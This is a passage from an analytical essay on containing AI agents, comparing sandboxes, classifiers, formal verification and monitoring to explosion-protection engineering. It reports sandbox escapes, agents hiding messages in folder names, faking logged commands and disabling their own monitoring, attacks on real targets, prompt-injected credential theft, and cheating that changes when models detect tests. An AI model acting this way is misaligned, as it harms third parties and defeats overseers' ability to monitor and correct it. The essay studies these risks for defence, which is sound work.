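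Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three designs. The first uses a container, which isolates a group of programs from the rest of a computer. The third uses a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system.

| Product | Where the agent's programs run | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | No files on the user's computer |
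| Claude Code, for programmers | A sandbox on the user's computer | Files to read, one project folder to change, and no network by default |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user chose, plus any connections the user adds |

Claude Code originally relied on its users to approve every file change, command and use of the network. They approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests increased. Adding the sandbox cut requests by 84%. Cowork has a fixed boundary because an office worker can't be expected to judge a programmer's commands.

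A limit on what a model can access can work even when someone has fooled both the user and the model. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences in the model look for actions the user did not want, but here the user had asked for the action. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would work in such a case.

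Those limits can have gaps. Files once left a Cowork user's folder while the sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic now treats approval of a web address as approval of everything the service at that address can do. The part that failed was one the company had built itself, while the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring. IMCA's safety notice describes an explosion-proof enclosure that killed an engineer and similarly had no gauge to show the pressure inside.

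Buyers may struggle to compare sandboxes. The programmer Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account but complained that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a given sandbox.

### A proof about the software around the model

Testing can miss a flaw in a sandbox for years. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw that had been in the core of the Linux operating system for nearly a decade. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, cite it as a reason to seek proof that at least one layer of containment works. They chose to verify the agent framework, the program that turns a model's output into actions.

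The proof assumes nothing about the model's intentions or intelligence. It treats the model as a procedure that may return any action on a fixed menu, with any details, such as any file name. Programmers call this a "havoc" assumption. The framework must behave safely whatever the procedure returns.

The framework is PocketFlow, a deliberately tiny one of about 100 lines, and the menu has four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney proved that three rules hold for every possible sequence of these actions:

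- The agent reads files only inside its assigned folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It never takes more than a set number of steps.

The proof compares two descriptions of the framework, one that is easy to reason about and a more detailed one that is closer to the working program. The framework starts in state *s*, and the model's action *a* results in an effect *e* and a next state *s*′. A safety rule is a statement Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that is true when the effect is permitted. If the framework rejects an action, *e* is "no effect".

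Moon and Varshney first show that Π holds at every step of the simple description, for any sequence of actions. They then show that the two descriptions start in matching states, and that every step of the detailed one matches a step of the simple one with the same action. A detailed step is safe whenever its matching simple step is safe. The first detailed step is therefore safe and leaves the two descriptions in matching states, so the same reasoning applies to the second step and every later one. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checked the argument.

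Making a model more capable doesn't help it get around this proof as long as it has to choose from the menu. Intrinsic safety has a similar strength, since its energy limit applies even to sparks that nobody foresaw.

But the guarantee holds only if every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the menu. If the agent can reach a file or the network by another route, the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover faults in the operating system, the hardware or the Python software that runs the finished program. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend putting a verified framework inside a sandbox.

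The choice of rules matters just as much. The tool rule checks only whether a tool is on the list, so if the plant approves an e-mail tool, the rule does not restrict what the agent writes or to whom. If the list includes a general command line, the rule guarantees little, because one permitted action can do almost anything. The method does not cover lies and manipulation, because detecting them requires interpreting the model's words.

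One of the paper's experiments produced a correct proof of an almost useless statement. Language models wrote specifications and proofs for two example agents in four runs. The second agent looks up documents, but the template for the safety rules had no entry for documents. In the run where the language model had access to the agent's code, it left the template's list of tool calls empty. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no calls were recorded, and no rule covered the documents. The specification still passed all three automatic quality checks. The early standard for non-sparking motors had a similar gap.

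PocketFlow is also far simpler than the frameworks most companies use. Moon and Varshney say the method should next be tested on larger frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

### Classifiers and vetted users

The usual tool for exclusion is a classifier that runs while people are using the model. Unlike classifiers that filter training data, it does not change the model's abilities. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer.

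Access vetting screens users rather than requests. Anthropic does both with a single model, which it sells under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos.

When Fable's classifiers block a request, as they do for high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, an older and less capable model answers instead. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

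When the first version came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In early tests of Fable 5.2, the company counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

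The fall in blocks is good evidence of a lower cost, but it reveals almost nothing about effectiveness. Suppose that a million requests include 100 dangerous ones, and that a classifier catches 99 of these but also blocks 1% of the harmless requests:

99 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 10,098 blocks

A fall of 55% would leave 4,544 blocks, which could still include all 99 dangerous requests or none of them. A developer can find out only by testing the classifier on requests already known to be dangerous.

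Even a low failure rate can add up if an attacker keeps trying. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7, but the success rate was 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Anthropic's automatic check on Claude Code's actions catches about 83% of those that go beyond what the user wanted.

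Vetting avoids blocking legitimate specialists, but it relies on them to stay honest and to keep their accounts secure. Some customers can also use Mythos without the cybersecurity vetting. Pogorelec notes that Claude Enterprise customers have access to it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Limits on what these customers can do have to come more from the product than from the vetting.

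### What happens when a safeguard stops

Clean air protects the pump motor only while it keeps flowing. Classifiers likewise protect only while they screen what passes between the user and the model. Someone who stole the model's weights would have the model without the classifiers.

A developer has to decide in advance what happens if a classifier crashes, just as a plant has to decide what happens if a motor loses pressure. The service could refuse all requests, send them to a weaker model or let them through unchecked. Letting them through would avoid disrupting customers, but the failure might go unnoticed. Fable's switch to an older model depends on the classifier catching a request, so it doesn't help if the classifier has stopped catching them. A stuck pressure sensor causes the same problem, and the remedy for both is regular testing with inputs whose correct result is known.

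Anthropic faced a similar choice with Cowork. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, which was safe but left Cowork unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that handles conversation with the user outside the machine and kept code execution inside. If the machine fails now, Claude can still help the user find the fault. Similarly, when a motor loses pressure, plants can leave on equipment that is already safe to run in the surrounding zone.

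Startup order also matters. By January 2026 Anthropic had received three reports of Claude Code running instructions before the user had agreed to trust a project. The fix made the program wait for that agreement, much as a purge interlock delays a motor's start. Harmful instructions from an earlier session can also remain in an agent's stored memory, like vapour left in the casing. For this reason, Anthropic expects checks at the start of each session to become more common.

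Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) proposes planting honeytokens, which are decoys such as false passwords that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. If an agent uses one, checks in the system that runs the model can detect this and stop the agent. A decoy can reveal only the agents that come across it, so an agent could exceed its limits elsewhere without triggering these checks.

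### How models behave in a weak sandbox

Developers can also measure what a model does when its sandbox has a hole. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. The tests used 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. A stronger sandbox surrounded each weak one to protect real systems. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

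Failure rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The newest models, including Mythos 5.2, reached outside or tried to in 21–32% of scenarios, but usually went no further. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. By the strictest measure, which counts only use without reasonable authorization, 杨 gives rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models.

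The improvement is large, but mainly in what models do with things they find outside the sandbox. A sandbox that a model reaches outside in a fifth of cases is still a poor one, and the next model might behave differently.

When the researchers described the sandbox and its rules, and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, the models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often. The researchers then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command. With all three measures, unauthorized use fell to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. Anthropic does not fully know why its newer models do better. It warns that the percentages are not the chances of misbehaviour in real use, and that these measures cannot replace repairs to the sandbox.

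Another reason for caution is that models may recognize a test. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a separate set of Anthropic's behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% of those for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal signals suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for publishing little on whether this makes the model behave better or worse.

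### Incidents in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company searched its own records in response and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an organization's systems during a hacking test.

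That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, which came to light in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would understate the rate, because an agent without an internet connection could not have caused such an incident. The scan's first stage, which looked for signs of a connection, flagged only 9.2 million transcripts.

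In all four cases, the test's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The network isolation had never been in place, just as pressurization was missing on the offshore motor that exploded in 2003.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected its tests to the internet, a normal practice that it has since ended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, and affected real people and organizations. These were hacking exercises without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate for ordinary work is probably much lower. In another case, which Anthropic rated low in severity, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 read files beyond its test environment.

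OpenAI has published other incidents. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In October, ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. An agent's monitoring needs at least as much protection against bypass as a pressurized motor's interlocks, because the agent may be able to switch the monitoring off.

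Anthropic paused its external hacking tests after the July discoveries. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* summarizes the new rules. Testers now use stronger sandboxes without internet access, state the task's limits explicitly and check the sandbox for ways out before each run. Live monitoring can block an action, end the run and alert a person. Like a pressurized motor, the tests now have a check before the start and a defined response if something goes wrong.

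### What developers commit to in advance

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores these frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses "containment" more narrowly than this section has so far, to mean security measures that stop a thief from taking a model or the model from copying itself to outside systems.

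The score for risk treatment includes containment, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a system is safe. The median company scored 21%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left major decisions open. The plans had especially little detail on loss of control, where companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Nobody outside a company can check a promise to develop suitable safeguards the way an inspector can measure whether a motor's casing holds 50 pascals.

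The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. For example, Anthropic is quite specific about its sandboxes, but it describes its current engineering and does not commit to keeping it.

### When prevention fails

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for a much worse failure than any of these incidents, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly. He distinguishes accidents, such as many trading agents reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, from deliberate resistance by an AI.

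For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers that cut connections automatically and are quick to reset. These are unrelated to the training method called circuit-breaking. Stock exchanges already use similar breakers to halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Against an AI that resists, he proposes increasingly severe steps. Each step needs approval from a higher authority and stays in place until people have verified that the threat is over.

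Both kinds of response come in three classes. Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre. Class 1 restricts data centres, networks or robots more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. After a response of any class, responders must remove the threat before they restore service, because otherwise the threat would return when the power came back on.

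Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a compromised breaker disconnects the system. This is sensible for one data centre, but disconnection isn't always safe. For example, it would be dangerous to cut power to a hospital or a reactor's coolant pump. He accepts that automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

Gruetzemacher leaves the detection of an incident outside his plan, and argues that the response should work even when detection is poor. That is hard to accept for circuit breakers, which need some signal to trip them. The search of Anthropic's transcripts shows how slow detection can be, since the January incident went unnoticed until August. Class 1 also assumes that the authorities can reach the computers the AI depends on, and Gruetzemacher warns that they may not be able to if the AI has spread to ordinary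 consumer devices.

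## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Suppose a vaccine laboratory wants an AI agent that reads new papers, analyses data and orders supplies. The agent needs to know biology well and have internet access. Someone might ask it how to make a virus more dangerous, or the agent might do damage itself, for example by breaking into another laboratory's computers.

Each kind of AI safeguard has a rough counterpart in electrical explosion protection. Filtering biology out of the training data is like limiting the energy in a circuit. A sandbox is like a flameproof box, and classifiers and user vetting are like the clean air that keeps gas out of a motor. Refusal training is closest to the method called "increased safety", because it makes known problems less likely but leaves the model's underlying ability in place.

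### What the designer has to know beforehand

Intrinsic safety protects against sparks that nobody foresaw, but the designer has to know every source of energy in the circuit and which faults to assume. Data filtering has a similar advantage, because a developer who removes virology from the training data doesn't have to imagine each way someone could misuse it. But the developer also needs to know every way the missing knowledge could come back, and those ways can change. Lee and colleagues point out that abilities can emerge from scale, fine-tuning or the software around a model without anyone specifying them. They add that a supplier may update a model outside the control of the organisation using it. The laboratory's safety argument could therefore stop being true even if nobody there changed anything.

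The designer of a flameproof box needs to know how strong an explosion inside it can be, but not what will ignite the gas. The amount of gas in the box limits the explosion's strength, although an electric arc can push it past that limit. A sandbox with no outside connection limits damage in a comparable way. If the sandbox holds, an agent can at worst ruin its contents, and the laboratory can keep copies of them.

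An internet connection removes that limit, because the possible damage then depends on the systems at the other end. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian user who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on a gym class waiting list. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, and then could not restore that person's place. The weakness was in the gym's software, so whoever set up the agent could hardly have measured it in advance.

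Increased safety and refusal training need the most foresight, because they depend on a list of everything that could go wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers' assumptions about what a system might do can easily leave out things it can do. Motor engineers needed more than 20 years to recognise all the sparks described earlier, even though the physics of motors stayed the same, and AI developers have much less time before the next model.

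*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticizes the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by nearly 100 experts, for listing risks without considering how complete the list was. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), accepts that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. When failures are new, a developer can usually meet the requirements of a closed sandbox and partly meet those of a filter, but cannot provide a complete list of risks. This is a problem for the laboratory, whose agent needs both biology and the internet.

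### Harm has no unit like the joule

Engineers can cap energy because it is conserved. If a barrier lets through at most 0.65 watts, a device beyond it cannot keep drawing more unless it has its own source. The cap is useful because ignition requires a minimum energy. A spark below about 20 microjoules will not ignite hydrogen, even though a hydrogen explosion would release billions of times as much energy.

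Information has neither property, since copying a file doesn't use it up and nobody has found an amount too small to do harm. A ten-character password takes up only 80 bits, so a cap on how much data the agent could send would have to be impractically low to stop it from sending one. The harm from an action also depends on where it happens. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

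Developers and users can cap other things instead.

| What they cap | What this prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Probably, the abilities of much larger models | Gains from better methods, fine-tuning and added tools |
| Permissions | Use of any file, tool or web address that is not on a list | Harmful use of anything on the list |
| Spending | Emptying the laboratory's account | A cheap but dangerous order |
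| The force of a robot arm | Crushing someone's hand | Knocking over a flask of virus |

The cap on force comes closest to intrinsic safety. An arm that can push with only 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, can't crush a hand, whatever commands the software sends. Permissions are also a firm limit if something outside the model enforces them, but they limit which kinds of action are possible, not how much harm those actions can do. The gym's booking system, for example, was something the agent was allowed to use.

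Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, write that policymakers are looking for a threshold at which models become dangerous, but have no meaningful basis for choosing one. Rathi and Radford's measure of filtering, which converts lost medical ability into an equivalent amount of training compute, is more informative. But it measures how well a model predicts medical text, not how much harm the model could do.

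Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, compares the containment of AI to a nuclear power plant, where operators keep a chain reaction at a safe level. He concedes that intelligence has no linear scale, which makes a cap on ability hard to set. He also suggests capping the number of times people use a very capable AI. If each use has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through *n* uses safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 uses with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each:

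(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.90, or 90%

This could help with an AI that answers a few very hard questions. But the laboratory's agent might take 1,000 actions a day, and with the same risk per action, it would have only a 5% chance of going 30 days without a failure. The formula also assumes that somebody knows *p* and that *p* stays the same between uses.

### Gas does not look for a gap

Explosion protection can rely on some coincidences being unlikely, such as a spark occurring in Zone 2 while gas is present. It could not rely on this against an arsonist, who would wait until gas was present before making a spark.

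People who attack AI systems are more like the arsonist. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a UK government announcement, describes how long expert testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, but every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. A flameproof box would fail its test if it let propane through, even after holding it back for several hours.

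Models can search for gaps too. Lu and Bengio describe in more detail how OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents worked in an isolated test environment but could install software through a service called Artifactory. As early as May, they found they could leave notes there for agents in other test sessions. Heavy use later stopped Artifactory working. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July, which erased the notes, and the agents started writing messages in folder names instead. They also found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. By contrast, an explosion that gets through one flameproof joint does not make the next box easier to get through.

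In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert.

A sandbox may also become less effective as models improve. Switching to a new model could be like moving a box made for propane into hydrogen, where the same gap may be too wide. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this work, describes a test in which researchers had models try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for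 earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

Worst-case limits, such as those Moon and Varshney proved, are more reliable against an opponent that searches for weaknesses, because they apply whether the model chooses its actions randomly or strategically. But an agent that searches is much more likely than one acting at random to find any route the proof does not cover.

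### When a model recognises the test

Certifying a flameproof box relies on the assumption that every box of that design will behave like the sample tested in the laboratory. Testing a sample suits AI models better in one respect, because copies of a model have exactly the same weights, whereas no two metal castings are identical. But a model, unlike a box, may behave differently because it is being tested.

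In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reported in December 2026.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance". In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found signs that Fable 5.2 lacks it. On one task, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result is right, a test that the model knew was a test would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task almost fivefold.

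A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked people outside the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

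A bad result in a behaviour test is therefore more informative than a good one. Sandboxes and spending limits do not have this problem, because they cannot recognise a test. The laboratory can test them much as an engineer tests a box, although it may still miss a route nobody thought to try.

### Safety of the part and safety of the whole

System safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems, suggests a broader objection. Dobbe argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users, its surroundings and the organisation that runs it, so an AI model cannot be safe in isolation. Safety is also different from the reliability of a single component. For example, a weather prediction can be wrong without making a flight unsafe, because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

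Kroll and colleagues add that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. They write that Boeing told regulators a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, the pilots did not learn of the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Dobbe thinks general-purpose AI is especially difficult because of the "curse of flexibility". The strength of metal limits what an engineer can build with it, but software has no such physical limit and tends to grow until people can no longer understand it. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

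The history of explosion protection supports much of this objection. At Dutch Creek, the compartment's design mattered less than how people had wired and closed it. The word "intrinsic" is also a little misleading, because an intrinsically safe sensor depends on a barrier in another building.

Engineers do still certify individual parts. The barrier's ratings hold for every properly installed copy, and an installer can use them to check a new combination. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model and others around it, and that ruling out either kind is unhelpful. This fairly describes the pump room. AI developers, however, mostly lack figures like the barrier's that would remain useful when someone connects a model to something new.

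A safety argument for AI therefore has to describe a particular system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends giving reviewers a model of both the system and its environment. Google DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", but it did not fully specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or with what oversight.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests drawing the system's boundary around the conditions that its designers can partly control. For the vaccine laboratory, that would include the researchers, the purchasing software and the person responsible for stopping the agent. This person has to be able to switch the agent off and also see what it is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's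 warning, found that some of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

### Two safeguards where the hazard is constant

The zone rules require more fault tolerance where gas is present more often, and a similar rule could guide how much protection an AI agent gets. An agent that reads web pages may regularly come across hidden instructions from attackers. At the 0.1% success rate that Anthropic gave for single attempts, an attack would succeed about once every three years against an agent that read one malicious page a day, and about once every ten days if it read a hundred a day. An agent that read only the laboratory's own files would come across hidden instructions far less often and could run with less protection.

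Unlike the zones, an AI rule would also have to grade severity, because the harm from AI can range from a lost place in a gym class to help with making a biological weapon. Developers already do this roughly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

When equipment in Zone 0 relies on two safeguards, they have to be independent. Dung and Mai (2025) show how much independence matters in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were unrelated, but 10% of the time if the same conditions defeated them all. Dung and Mai compared seven real approaches to making AI models safe, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions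 that could defeat one would also defeat others.

The IEC requires two combined protection methods to work on different principles and to have no failure in common. Many pairs of AI safeguards would not meet these conditions. Refusal training and an output classifier both depend on recognising harmful text, so a well-disguised request might get past both. Even safeguards that seem unrelated, such as filtered training data and network isolation, can fail together, because one hole in the isolation would let an agent reach other computers and look up the biology left out of its training data.

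A monitor that relies on the agent's own records is not independent either. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI's agents developed ways to make records show a different command from the one they had run. Lu and Bengio propose a monitor that receives a one-way copy of the agent's actions and that the agent cannot write to or influence.

The laboratory could avoid part of the problem by splitting its agent in two, much as a plant puts a stirrer's motor outside the tank. One model, trained without the most dangerous biology, would search the internet and collect papers. The other would be trained with that biology but have no network connection, and read the papers from a folder it could not change. The separation would not be perfect, because the first model would pick up some biology from the papers. Kroll and colleagues prefer designing out a hazard in this way to adding controls over it.

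The second model would still need to order supplies. It could fill in a fixed form, which purchasing software would check against a list of permitted products before a researcher approved the order. The software would block unlisted products even if the researcher approved the order without looking, and the researcher might notice a strange order if the list was wrong. The two checks work on different principles, but a stolen password could defeat both if one account controlled them, so the laboratory should use separate accounts.

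None of this would stop a researcher who wanted dangerous advice, because the second model exists to tell people about biology and a sandbox cannot contain what they have already read. The laboratory could vet its researchers and use a classifier to block dangerous answers, but these safeguards would not be independent. A person who had deceived the vetters would also be unusually willing to spend hours looking for a jailbreak, so the failure of the first safeguard would make the failure of the second more likely, as when a faulty circuit overheats the resin around it. By the standard of Zone 0, the laboratory should not count them as two safeguards. It would be safer to give the second model only the biology that its vaccine work requires.
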